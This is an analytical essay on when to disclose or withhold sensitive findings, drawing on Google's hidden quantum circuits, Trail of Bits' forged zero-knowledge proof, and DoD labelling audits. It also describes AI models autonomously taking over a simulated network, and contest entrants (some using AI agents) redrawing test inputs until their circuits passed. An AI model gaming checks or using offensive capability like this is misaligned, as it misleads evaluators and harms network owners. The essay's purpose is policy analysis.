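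Google's program read the circuit as a list of operations, each with a number from 0 to 17 for its type. To save computing time, it did not check that the numbers were in that range. Trail of Bits used a number outside the range to make the program carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. A second flaw let the same qubit be both the input and the output of an operation, which reset it to zero. A real quantum circuit can't erase a qubit like this, because its gates have to be reversible. Combining the flaws let Trail of Bits pass off an ordinary computer program as an efficient quantum circuit.

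This still took some skill. The first working version used 1,288 qubits, 113 more than Google's smaller circuit, so Trail of Bits had to find a more compact way to do the arithmetic. The final circuit used 1,164 qubits and about 6 million Toffoli gates, but the gate count in the proof was zero. Any expert would have been suspicious of zero, but Trail of Bits could have put any number in the proof, including a believable one, and Google's original verification software would have accepted it.

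Google fixed the flaws, which did not affect its scientific claims. The forgery shows that readers of such a proof, though they no longer need to trust the scientists' opinion of their own circuit, still need the checking program, the compiler and the proof software to be free of serious errors. Trail of Bits says it could find the flaws only because Google had published its simulator with good documentation. An AI developer should therefore publish its checking program and let outsiders attack it before anyone relies on a proof.

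Babbush and colleagues pointed out that a large enough quantum computer could forge the final proof, because the proof relies on elliptic curves.

### The reconstruction

The secret lasted two months after the announcement, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published a full design with code on 1 June in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). The design needs about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates.

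Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day and explained how he had done it. The part of point addition that uses the most resources is a multiplication. Four months before the announcement, a Google paper about a different quantum algorithm had described a more compact way to multiply. Schrottenloher read Google's earlier papers and combined their ideas. Trail of Bits had also made partial progress in April, when it inferred from older publications that Google must have found a way to avoid storing about 512 extra qubits during one step.

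*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents improved a point-addition circuit and published every accepted version. The contest ranked circuits by the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July the best score was 1.496 billion, half of Google's 2.993 billion. The contest's task was slightly easier than Google's, because one of the two points was an ordinary known value, so the organisers also built a version suitable for the full attack. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both this paper and Google's.

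| Circuit | Date | Qubits | Toffoli gates per point addition | Could outsiders inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 31 March | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No |
| Google, fewest gates | 31 March | 1,425 | 2.1 million | No |
| Trail of Bits forgery | 17 April | 1,164 | 0 reported, about 6 million in fact | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1 June | 1,192 | About 2.4 million | Yes |
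| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1 June | 1,446 | About 1.9 million | Yes |
| ECDSA.Fail, version for the full attack | September | 1,162 | About 1.7 million | Yes |

The teams count some costs differently, so small gaps in the table don't mean much.

The contest also showed how people game a test whose inputs depend on the thing being tested. It used the same method as Google to generate inputs from the circuit, so some contestants changed an irrelevant number in their circuits until they drew inputs on which the circuit passed or scored better. Of the 400 accepted changes that Long and colleagues classified, 19 only redrew the inputs, and about half of the changes they audited combined a redraw with a real change.

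### Publish openly or publish nothing

Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year, and he concluded, "We should just publish openly." He gave three reasons besides the clues in Google's own papers. Announcing a secret solution draws attention to the problem, and quantum computing is such a small field that the number of people working on it could easily grow a hundredfold. A problem is also easier to solve once people know it has a solution. Finally, a ruthless government can learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details.

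The evidence for the first two reasons is suggestive but not conclusive. Gidney said the paper led directly to a public challenge on the same problem, but if Google had published the circuits, people would probably have competed to improve those too. The earlier papers may have mattered more than the announcement. A finding that doesn't build on published work could stay secret for longer.

The two months of secrecy also achieved very little. A delay is useful if defenders can finish a repair before it ends, or if attackers could have used the information in the meantime. Google aims to move its own systems to quantum-resistant cryptography by 2029, and no machine could have run the circuits in April or May of 2026. Trail of Bits also pointed out that researchers ordinarily publish the details of software flaws after a fix and a short embargo, and that a proof does not replace the benefits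 of that disclosure.

Ivezic (2026), in *The Coming CRQC Blackout*, agrees that openness is better for defenders but predicts that lawyers and security officials will draw the opposite lesson. Google's secret came out because outsiders had an announcement, exact figures and a trail of earlier papers to work from, and a laboratory that publishes nothing gives them none of these. Ivezic points to two secrets that lasted much longer. The British intelligence agency GCHQ devised what became known as RSA encryption in 1973 and kept its work classified until 1997. IBM discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers in 1974 and, at the request of the US National Security Agency, kept it secret until after academics had found it independently in the late 1980s.

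These cases show that an institution can keep quiet for decades, but in both of them outsiders made the discovery anyway. Silence also leaves defenders unable to tell a laboratory that has found nothing from one that isn't allowed to speak, so they don't know how urgently to act. Partial disclosure avoids this problem. Silence helps fraudsters too, because they can claim to have broken a cipher and blame secrecy for the lack of evidence. Ivezic suggests demanding a demonstration on a public example, such as factoring a well-known large number or producing a valid signature without having been given the key. This is often a better test than a zero-knowledge proof because it is simpler to check. However, it only works once somebody can carry out the attack, and Google's result was a resource estimate for a machine that doesn't exist.

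Another team published its work openly on the same day as Google. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a quantum computer made of individually trapped atoms. Most of the team worked at Oratomic, a quantum computing company in California. With about 12,000 physical qubits, the machine would need roughly 264 days to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, and with about 26,000 it might need 10 days. The team published the error-correcting codes and the layout for the smaller machine, and the main assumptions behind both time estimates. According to Ivezic, Oratomic argued in a separate statement that withholding the work would slow the whole field, and that credible numbers give researchers, companies and governments a common reference point.

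Even so, readers could not check everything. The 10-day estimate depends on error-correcting codes that Cain and colleagues were saving for a later paper. They also based both elliptic-curve times on the gate counts for Google's hidden circuits, so those times were only as reliable as Google's proof. Their use of the gate counts also shows that another team could build on Google's work without seeing the circuits.

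### How far an AI score resembles a quantum circuit

In principle, an AI developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to support a benchmark score. It would publish cryptographic fingerprints of the model, the questions and the answer key, and then prove, for example, that the model answered at least 70% of the questions correctly. Readers could check this claim without seeing any of the questions.

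The amount of computation required is a serious obstacle, because the software has to prove every step and a large language model performs billions of operations to produce each word. A program also has to be able to do the marking. In the uplift study, people wrote the plans and experts judged them, so a proof could cover the calculation of the averages but not the marking. And unless a company commits to its random settings beforehand, it can rerun a test with different ones and keep the run it likes best, as the contestants did.

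The larger difference is that a test score is harder to interpret. Point addition has a right answer for every input, and experts agree on how the operation contributes to the attack. But readers can't tell from a score of 70% on biology questions whether the model could help someone make a weapon. They would still need to know whether the questions were any good, which they can't judge from a fingerprint.

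A proof is also much better at showing that something is possible than that it isn't. Google had to show only that one circuit exists, and a single successful run shows that a model can break into a particular test network. But when a developer claims that its model can't do something dangerous, the claim covers every prompt and tool that anyone might try. Proving that the model failed 1,000 times doesn't show that it will fail on the next prompt. A proof of the score also can't show how hard the testers tried, which an outside reviewer can judge.

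Google's experience applies most directly to elicitation methods. Like the circuits, these methods usually combine ideas others have already published, so rivals may reconstruct one soon after hearing that it works. They are also more dangerous than the circuits were, because an attacker can use them immediately on an existing model. A finding about an unreleased model will probably stay secret for longer, but regulators and researchers have no independent way to learn what the company knows.

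### Two AI disclosures from late 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic faced a choice like Google's and published. An internal version of its Claude model had found new results about lattice cryptography, which underlies some of the main replacements for elliptic curves. On 30 November the company released four papers. One describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), the proofs are checked in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a mathematical argument.

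A panel of cryptographers then assessed what the attack meant in practice. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that it does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards based on lattices. The panel expected the attack to improve and still advised organisations to continue moving to the new methods. (Britain's cybersecurity agency said that the papers were separate from an undisclosed cryptographic discovery that alarmed US officials the same week.)

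Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but the panel had to decide whether the theorem threatened a system in use. Anthropic's decision to publish is easier to defend because the attack did not break a current standard.

On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), which reports that two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The cyber range, a practice network for testing attacks, had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research to get through it. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

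| | Anthropic's lattice papers | The institute's cyber range report |
|---|---|---|
| What readers received | Four papers, including the attack itself | The models' names, the success rate, the test conditions and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| What stayed out of their reach | The internal model that found the results | The models with their safeguards turned off, as the institute tested them |
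| What they could verify | The mathematics, by following the proofs | Very little directly, since repeating the test would take the same network and the same access to the models |
| Whose word they had to take | Anthropic's, on how the model found the results | The institute's, on nearly everything |

Anthropic's papers contain two claims. One is about lattices, and a competent reader can check it without trusting anybody. The other, the capability finding, is that an AI system can make discoveries like these. The proofs don't show how many attempts the model needed or how much guidance people gave it.

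The institute's report is more like a statement by an outside reviewer, since the institute did not build the models. It concluded that the result supports OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the models' cyber abilities. It also disclosed that no defenders were active during the test and that a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, both of which make the result less impressive. Readers could not have discovered the error themselves, so its disclosure is a reason to trust the rest of the report.

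The institute could let readers check more without giving attackers anything to use. It could publish a fingerprint of the complete logs now and have a second government institute rerun part of the test. If the models found flaws in real software, the first institute could release the logs once the vendors had fixed those flaws. Anyone could then use the fingerprint to confirm that the logs had not changed since December.

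## Whether people follow the rules

Tiers and lists of vetted readers protect a finding only if staff label each file correctly and send it only to the people the label allows. The Department of Defense has had decades to train its staff to do this, but when auditors checked its documents, some offices got almost everything right and others almost nothing, mostly for mundane reasons.

### The 2023 audit

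The most detailed figures come from the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Implementation and Oversight of the Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023), which covered ten parts of the department and three contractors. The department's CUI rules, issued in March 2020, require the letters "CUI" in a document's header and footer, and a first-page block naming the responsible office, a contact, the type of information and any limit on who may read it.

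Auditors checked 300 documents and found that 139 (46%) lacked the header and footer and 145 (48%) lacked the block. Without the block, a reader who wants to pass the document on doesn't know whom to ask. Another 26 documents (9%) had faulty paragraph codes.

Compliance was worse in emails. The auditors picked 370 employees and searched the emails each had sent on a randomly assigned date for terms such as "CUI". They found 31 emails, of which 27 lacked the header and footer and 13 lacked the block. The search could not find sensitive emails that used none of the terms, so it probably missed some of the most carelessly handled ones.

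The auditors also asked 372 staff for their training certificates, and 84 (23%) had no current one. Half of those 84 worked at Space Command, which had no CUI programme when the auditors visited. Elsewhere, 42 of 328 staff (13%) had no current certificate.

These samples were nonstatistical, so the percentages do not apply to the whole department. The differences between units are more informative.

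| Unit | Documents without header and footer | Staff without a current certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Army Combined Arms Support Command | 44 of 44 | 2 of 44 |
| Navy Carrier Strike Group One | 32 of 36 | 2 of 30 |
| Air Force 363d Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Wing | 33 of 45 | 4 of 44 |
| Marine Corps logistics systems office | 18 of 43 | 10 of 42 |
| Office of Local Defense Community Cooperation | 3 of 12 | 0 of 29 |
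| Space Force 11th Delta Operations Squadron | 3 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| Special Operations Command headquarters | 4 of 24 | 11 of 45 |
| Director, Operational Test and Evaluation | 1 of 36 | 0 of 32 |
| Defense Threat Reduction Agency | 1 of 43 | 10 of 45 |
| Space Command | Not checked | 42 of 44 |

The overall rate depends heavily on how many documents the auditors took from each unit. The Air Force wing listed 3,139 of the 5,527 documents available to the auditors, but they checked only 45 of the wing's documents. Weighting each unit by the number of documents it listed would raise the share without a header and footer from 46% to about 69%.

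### Old templates did more damage than poor training

Officials at the three worst units, in the Army, Navy and Air Force, all blamed databases and templates that still printed "For Official Use Only", the label that CUI had replaced. The Army's document registry made staff choose a label from a menu that did not include CUI. Some Air Force staff could not edit the old label out of standard templates.

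At these three units, 87% of the documents lacked the header and footer, compared with 17% at the other six. Most staff at the three units had been trained. Of the 118 whose records the auditors checked, all but 8 had a current training certificate, but training could not help those whose software offered them the wrong label. The Army had asked for a fix to its document-writing system in January 2021, and in 2023 it expected the fix by May 2025.

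Other staff forgot, or didn't know that the rules covered drafts of pending decisions. Nobody was checking, either. The department required its units to report each year on a sample of their classified documents, but not on their CUI. The Army's security chief also blamed thin guidance, noting that the CUI instruction had 37 pages while the rules for classified information filled a directive, an instruction and three manuals. But the auditors thought the CUI instruction and its marking guide were mostly sufficient, and the units with almost no errors had used the same guidance.

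The contractors did better. Of 103 documents at the three companies, three lacked the header and footer and one lacked the block. However, government staff had written the 39 documents at one company. The contractors wrote the other 64, including the three with missing headers, which were all at the same firm. Another firm made one marking error in 43 documents but could not produce any training certificates. Three companies are too few to show that contractors in general are more careful.

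Each unit gave the auditors a list of documents it had already identified as CUI, and they checked the markings but not whether the information deserved a label. The audit therefore doesn't show how much sensitive material staff had failed to recognise or how much harmless material they had restricted, and its results can't be compared with the rates of overclassification that auditors found in classified files.

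### What units reported about themselves

After the audit, the department began collecting error rates from its own units. The units reviewed more than 48,000 documents from 2023 and 26,000 from 2024. They reported that 9% of the 2023 documents and 11% of the 2024 documents lacked the block, compared with the inspector general's figure of 48%.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's January 2026 advisory, *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*, argues that the self-reported figures understate the problem. The office's staff gathered more than 100 documents from four earlier evaluations about military aid to Ukraine and grouped repeated ones, which left 40 types. Of these, 28 (70%) had no block or still carried the old label.

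Some of the gap could be real improvement since the audit, and documents about Ukraine may be unusual. But a review of 48,000 documents is no more reliable than a review of 300 if the people who made the mistakes are also looking for them. By January 2026 the department had still not completed seven of the eight changes the audit recommended to the under secretary in charge of the programme.

The advisory also covered needless restriction. Staff can limit who may read a CUI document, and the two common limits, "Federal Employees Only" and "Federal Employees and Contractors Only", roughly match distribution statements B and C. All 12 document types with a proper block also had a limit, and eight used one of these two. Both limits exclude Congress under the definitions on the department's website, although a training aid on the same site suggested that they did not.

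Staff had little encouragement to leave a document open to other officials. The training course listed "None" as an option but did not explain when to choose it. Under a marking guide, a document with no limit was open to anyone with a lawful government purpose, but according to the department's website, a missing limit was an error. An employee who wanted to avoid an error therefore had a reason to add a restriction. The DoD Office of Inspector General recommended making "None" the default, and officials agreed.

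### When nobody knows who decides

Defence staff were already restricting reports out of habit in the 1990s. Before writing a training course on distribution statements, the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education interviewed defence staff about their difficulties. Its course manual, *How to Overcome Information Anxiety* (1998), lists these difficulties. Some groups had a favourite label ("We always use B"), and some documents had no label. People were also unsure whether the controlling office or the contractor doing the research should decide who could read the results. The manual gives no counts, so it doesn't show how common each problem was.

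The Department of Defense (DoD) and the organisations it hires can each leave the other to decide whether a technology is export-controlled. For *Export-Controlled Technology at Contractor, University, and Federally Funded Research and Development Center* (2004), auditors from the DoD Office of Inspector General visited 11 contractors, six universities and three research centres. Fifteen of the 20 relied on the contract to find out whether a technology was export-controlled, and ten of those relied on nothing else. But of 31 contracts that involved controlled technology, only eight mentioned export law. Twenty-one restricted publication without explaining why or which parts of the work were sensitive.

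At least two contractors and one university had given foreign nationals access without authorisation. At one company, four foreign nationals worked on a fuel valve for a fighter jet's engine under a contract that contained no restrictions. The university, which was developing a planning aid for air campaigns, saw no restrictive wording in its contract and assumed the work was fundamental research. However, the project involved classified information, and the department had to approve any publication. The other company had asked a government contracting officer, who gave permission for a foreign national to take part, but that permission did not replace an export licence.

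The 14 sites cleared for classified work had better precautions than the other six. Ten had a written plan for controlling access, compared with one of the six, and 13 had physical access controls, compared with none of the six. Cleared sites had to appoint a security officer and accept outside reviews, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, their precautions protected only the technology that somebody had identified as controlled. The auditors chose all 20 sites by judgement, partly because the sites worked on technology that foreign collectors wanted, so these rates don't describe defence research as a whole.

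### The prosecution of John Reece Roth

People who mishandle unclassified research rarely face criminal charges. As of 2012, the government had prosecuted only one university professor or administrator under the Arms Export Control Act, John Reece Roth, an electrical engineer at the University of Tennessee (Golden, *Why the Professor Went to Prison*, 2012).

Roth was a consultant to Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a small company co-founded by his former student Daniel Sherman. The Air Force was paying the company to develop plasma actuators for military drones. The actuators use ionised gas to control airflow over a wing. According to the Sixth Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States v. Roth* (2011), Roth signed a subcontract acknowledging that the work was subject to export controls. The contract also barred foreign nationals.

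He nevertheless brought in Xin Dai, a Chinese graduate student. Sherman objected, and they agreed that an American student would handle the controlled data, but Dai eventually received the weekly reports too. Under export law, showing controlled data to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export" (Brzezinski and Brackett, *Foreign Bribery and Illegal Exports*, 2011).

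In 2006 Roth wanted to replace Dai with an Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, who had already had access to the project's test equipment. The university's export control officer looked into the project, told Roth the data was controlled, and warned him not to take any of it on an upcoming trip to China. Roth took a printed report, a flash drive with more reports, and a laptop holding a separate proposal that included controlled data from Boeing. While in China, he had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email account.

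In 2008 a jury convicted him on all 17 counts: one of conspiracy, fifteen of illegal export and one of wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. He entered prison in January 2012, after his appeals failed, and left in 2015. Sherman testified against him and received 14 months. The company pleaded guilty to ten counts and went bankrupt. The university had reported the problem itself and faced no charges.

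Roth saw himself as a martyr for the open exchange of ideas. The Daily Beast's *Air Force Scientist Spilled No Secrets. He Still Went to Prison* reports that none of the information was classified, and that forensic tests showed he had not opened the project files on his laptop in China. It adds that at least six countries were researching plasma actuators, which the regulations did not mention by name. It also quotes a physicist at the Air Force Academy who found it "a little bit scary" that researchers could do their due diligence and still break the rules.

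On appeal, Roth argued that prosecutors should have had to prove he knew the items were on the government's list of controlled arms. The Sixth Circuit held that they only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, although another appeals court appeared to have required more in 1987. One of the prosecutors later said that Roth had never claimed to be ignorant of the rules, but had thought them unnecessary and believed he understood the technology better than the regulators did.

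Roth's conviction is easier to defend than his sentence. He had signed an acknowledgement and ignored a direct warning from the university's specialist, so he had good reason to know he was breaking the rules. But four years is a long sentence for an offence with no proven damage. The judge said that Roth's actions could have harmed national security, according to Physics Today's *Arms export law breaker to get prison sentence* (2009), while the FBI acknowledged that it did not know how China had used the information.

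Justice Department officials wanted the sentence to serve as a warning. It may deter people who know a rule and plan to ignore it, but the auditors mostly found people who had forgotten a rule or never heard of it, or whose software printed the wrong label. The government's treatment of universities is probably a more useful model for those cases. According to Golden, the government depends on universities to disclose violations and usually only warns them when they do. If an AI developer punished every mislabelled file, people would soon stop reporting them.

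### What an AI developer can copy

A developer can have its software apply the labels. The template for an evaluation report could block saving until the author has chosen a tier, a reason and a review date, and then print them on every page. To avoid repeating the Army's mistake, the developer would have to update the template on the day it changed the policy.

The default label also matters. When the 2023 audit recommended automatic CUI markings, a senior official in the Pentagon's weapons-testing office warned that staff might keep labelling documents that didn't need it. A template that fills in the strictest tier would lead to this kind of over-labelling. Requiring the author to choose a tier, with "no restriction" as an option, would take a few seconds longer but avoid much of the problem.

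Each document also needs one named owner who decides its tier and answers requests from other readers. For the invented uplift study, this might be the head of biological testing, with a deputy for when that person is away or leaves. The contract with an outside evaluator should name the owner and state which parts are restricted and why. This would prevent a repeat of 2004, when contractors waited for instructions in the contract that the officials writing it often left out.

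Finally, someone outside the team should check a random sample of files every year. The sample should include unlabelled files, to find any that needed a label, and restricted files, to find any that didn't. For each restricted file, the checker would ask the owner what harm a wider release would do, and loosen the label if the owner had no answer.

The company should sample each team separately, because an average can hide a team that labels nothing. Suppose that the checker draws 20 sensitive files from each team. If a team leaves half its sensitive files unlabelled, the chance that all 20 are correct is about one in a million. If it leaves 10% unlabelled, the chance is

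0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

A sample of 20 would therefore miss this smaller problem about one time in eight, which is tolerable if the check happens every year.

### Promises too vague to check

Auditors could count the Pentagon's mistakes because its rules were specific. For example, they could check whether a document had a header. AI developers' published commitments are much harder to check.

Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The standard was demanding for a young industry, but a company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would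 have scored 54%.

The scores cover risk management as a whole, not just disclosure, and they measure what companies wrote in 2025, which may differ from what they do. The most relevant finding is that most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. They also did not make clear who had the final say. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Some companies had also weakened commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

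The same wording would make a promise about disclosure almost meaningless. A company that promises to "share relevant findings with trusted partners as appropriate" could share nothing for a year and still claim to have kept its word. It could instead promise that the head of biological testing will send every finding above a stated threshold to a named agency within ten working days, or record a reason for not doing so. An auditor could then pick 20 findings and count how many went out on time.

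Companies have a reasonable case for some flexibility, because nobody can list in advance every finding a new model might produce. They also have a less admirable reason to stay vague in places like California, where a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. But the second promise still lets a company withhold any finding it likes, as long as it names the person who decides, meets a deadline and writes down why.

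## How restricted findings get out

A developer can fix its templates, pass every annual check and still lose control of a finding. A clerk may publish it by mistake, an employee may describe it to a reporter, an approved reader may pass it on, or a foreign intelligence service may collect it. Outsiders may also reach the same result independently, which is not a leak and needs a different response.

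### Clerical errors

In May 1979 Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found a report on hydrogen bomb design on the shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The report should have been secret, but according to GAO's *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979), the public had been able to read it there or request it since July 1975, and nobody had recorded who did.

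Officials had accidentally declassified the report during a hurried review of old files, in which they declassified nearly 1.5 million documents between 1971 and 1976. The reviewers took many shortcuts, and some lacked expertise in classification or the reports' subjects. GAO's *DOE's Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Design Documents* (1979) adds that a recheck of one group of documents found mistakes in about 6% of them. The rate for the other files is unknown, but even a rate a hundred times lower would mean about 900 documents declassified by mistake. An expert testified that declassifying one report was the worst breach of security since the Second World War, yet the Department of Energy seemed in no hurry to get it back.

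Restricted information was again declassified by mistake. Government Executive's *Nuclear secrets mistakenly declassified* (2000) reports that an audit of 948,000 declassified pages found restricted information on 14,890 of them, or 1.6%. Some of the pages described nuclear weapons from the 1950s and 1960s.

In 2009 the US government mistakenly published a draft of its first full list of civilian nuclear sites, after the markings changed as the document passed between offices. The list was for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. The Department of Energy and the nuclear regulator had marked their contributions "Official Use Only", but the combined draft carried only the international agency's own marking, which has no legal force in the United States. The State Department described the contents as "Sensitive but Unclassified" in its covering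 letter. Staff at the House of Representatives did not know that label and decided they could publish the draft. On 7 May the Government Printing Office put all 266 pages on its website. Federal agencies were using more than 107 different markings for sensitive unclassified information at the time, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

The list stayed online for almost four weeks, until the Federation of American Scientists found it and newspapers reported the mistake. Officials told GAO the release did not appear to have damaged national security. They had screened the draft for information of direct security significance before sending it to Congress, and most of the nuclear information in it was already public. They still thought collecting it in one document made it too sensitive to post. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO: Release of Nuclear Document Caused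 No Damage* calls it surprising that GAO accepted this view and responded to a harmless release by recommending rigorous new procedures.

None of the labels on the nuclear list stopped its publication, but screening had kept hazardous details out of it. An AI developer can do the same by leaving such details out of any document whose readers don't need them. The printing office proofread the list without asking whether it should be public, so a developer also needs someone to check with a file's owner before the file goes onto a public website or code repository.

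### Disclosure from inside

In early 2013 the chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the reliability of the US power grid, asked his staff to identify the most critical electricity substations and simulate their loss. One senior official wrote that the analysis would make "a very nice road map" for an attacker. The chairman wanted to show it to electricity companies to persuade them to improve their security. A senior official asked him to use generic examples instead, but he refused.

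Between June and October the chairman and his staff briefed industry, federal officials and congressional staff. National media mentioned the study the following February. In March 2014 *The Wall Street Journal* suggested that terrorists could black out the whole country by disabling nine key substations, according to Power Magazine's *OIG: Grid Threats Should Have Stayed Classified*.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015) called the commission's controls "severely lacking". Staff had labelled versions of the study inconsistently and had not always locked them away. Someone had taken parts of the study out of the building on a portable device and a personal laptop without authorisation. The commission had 106 signed non-disclosure agreements, 103 of them from industry, but some federal officials and congressional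 staff had seen the material without signing one. The former chairman said audiences had only viewed the slides, but some Department of Energy officials said they had received copies.

The inspector general did not prove who gave the press the details. The former chairman acknowledged discussing the general nature of the weaknesses with at least one journalist, but denied releasing anything specific. The commission also had no apparent way to penalise people who had left the government or had never worked for it.

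From July 2013, officials discussed at least four times whether the study might be classified, but the commission did not ask for a formal ruling until July 2014. The Department of Energy then decided it was unclassified, partly because the predicted blackout depended on very unlikely assumptions, such as the failure of every safety system at a time of peak demand. The commission had shown the study to industry as evidence of a serious threat, but then described the scenarios to the department as "hypothetical". The inspector general thought this discredited the commission's own results.

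A developer should determine what a finding shows and who may see it before the first outside briefing. The commission had a reason to avoid classification, since many of the people who could protect the substations had no clearance. But it could have briefed each company only on its own sites, so that far fewer people could disclose the full list.

### Foreign collection

The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated in its 1985 paper that about 90% of the roughly 100,000 documents Soviet collectors obtained each year were unclassified. Companies or governments had placed some control on 10 to 20% of the unclassified documents. Each year's collection therefore included about 10,000 classified documents, between 9,000 and 18,000 unclassified ones with some control, and more than 70,000 open to anyone.

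Much of what the United States knew about this programme came from a Soviet leak. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* traces the paper's information to the Farewell documents, which a KGB officer had passed to French intelligence.

Soviet collectors obtained much of the open material from databases and conferences. By Soviet estimates, information from a handful of conferences saved military researchers about 100 person-years of work. Soviet managers tended to inflate such savings to look important, but the American analysts thought these estimates were, if anything, conservative. The Soviets relied more on spies for restricted material. William Bell, a radar specialist at the American company Hughes Aircraft, worked for Polish intelligence from 1978 to 1981, and the paper credits his documents with advancing Soviet technology by about five years.

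The number of documents is a poor measure of the damage, because about three-quarters of the material the Soviets valued most had probably been under some Western control. The paper suggested screening databases for sensitive government information, but acknowledged that this could slow American research.

Checking what readers could infer from published papers and talks guards only against collection from open sources. An AI developer also needs protection against network intrusions and employees recruited as spies, because a distribution label will not stop either. That protection must also cover outside evaluators and contractors. The Soviets, for example, looked for American defence technology at foreign subsidiaries and partner companies as well as in the United States.

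### Approved readers who pass it on

Microsoft gives selected security companies details of flaws in its software shortly before it releases the fixes, so that they can protect their customers sooner. In July 2025 attackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into organisations around the world. Microsoft attributed some of the attacks to groups linked to the Chinese state. The attacks began around the time of the first fixes, which raised suspicion that one of the security companies had leaked the advance details.

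In August Microsoft confirmed that it had limited what some members receive. Companies in China and other countries that require them to report software flaws to the government would no longer get sample attack code, and would instead get a written description when the fix came out.

The timing does not prove a leak, because a researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May and the attackers could have found the flaws themselves. Microsoft did not publicly accuse any member when it announced the change. It had better evidence in 2012, when sample attack code for a different flaw appeared online and the researcher who had reported the flaw recognised his own test data in it. Microsoft investigated and expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement.

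The 2025 limits are reasonable even without proof, because a non-disclosure agreement cannot override a law that requires disclosure. But they also affect companies that have done nothing wrong and may delay protection for their customers. An AI developer that shares jailbreaks with other companies could adopt the same rule before anything leaks. It would ask each recipient which governments can demand the material and give less detail where the answer is worrying.

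The people a restriction is meant to keep out can also get sensitive information with official approval. In 1987 three US weapons laboratories approved nearly 300 requests for information from countries that officials believed had secret nuclear weapons programmes, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*. The information was unclassified but useful for weapons.

### What recall achieves once copies exist

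After the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, the US government withdrew more than 6,600 technical reports from public sale, mostly on chemical and biological weapons. Some were decades old, and buyers and libraries already had copies. The withdrawal made the reports harder for new readers to get, but earlier readers still had the information. A withdrawal can also draw attention to sensitive titles if people can compare old and new catalogues.

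The recall of the nuclear site list is one of the few whose success can be estimated. The printing office had printed more than 900 copies and shipped about 240 before it asked for them back. By December 2009 its safe held around 670, close to the number it had never shipped, so the recall may have recovered very few. Several websites still had copies in October, and the State Department got at least one site to remove the document.

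Even a much better recall would probably have missed some. If each of 240 recipients had a 95% chance of returning their copy, independently of the others, the chance of recovering all of them would be

0.95²⁴⁰ ≈ 1 in 220,000

and about 12 copies would remain on average. One would be enough for somebody to scan and post.

Finding mistakes in a large archive is also expensive. The Federation of American Scientists reported that, by a later count, the Department of Energy had spent nearly $22 million checking 204 million pages of declassified records. The department found 2,766 documents containing classified information, at a cost of almost $8,000 each.

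Recall works best within hours, when the developer knows every recipient and none has had time to share the file. It may also help later against an attacker who would not search very hard. It achieves nothing against an intelligence service that downloaded the file on the first day. The $8,000 may still be worth spending to recall a weapon design that will be dangerous for decades, but not to recall a jailbreak that the developer could block next week.

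### Leaks and independent rediscovery

In 1949, American officials debated in secret whether to build a hydrogen bomb. DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) argue in *Born Secret* that this secrecy made sense only if Soviet scientists would not think of the bomb themselves, and they did. In their view, the secrecy only kept the American public out of the decision. They were physicists who had helped the defence in a court case over nuclear secrecy, so they were not neutral, but their point about rediscovery does not depend on their side in the case.

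That case concerned Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. In 1978 and 1979 he spent six months working out how someone might design a hydrogen bomb, for an article in the magazine *The Progressive*. He used public sources, visits to weapons plants and interviews that officials had permitted. Someone may have let a secret slip, so his work does not clearly belong to either category.

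Leaks and independent rediscoveries call for different responses. After a leak, a developer can close the route, remove a reader from the distribution list or change how it stores the finding. If an outsider has rediscovered the finding, as happened with Google's quantum circuits, there is no route to close, and searching for a culprit wastes time. The developer should instead conclude that it overestimated how long the secret would last, and review any similar findings it is withholding, since other people may be close to those too.

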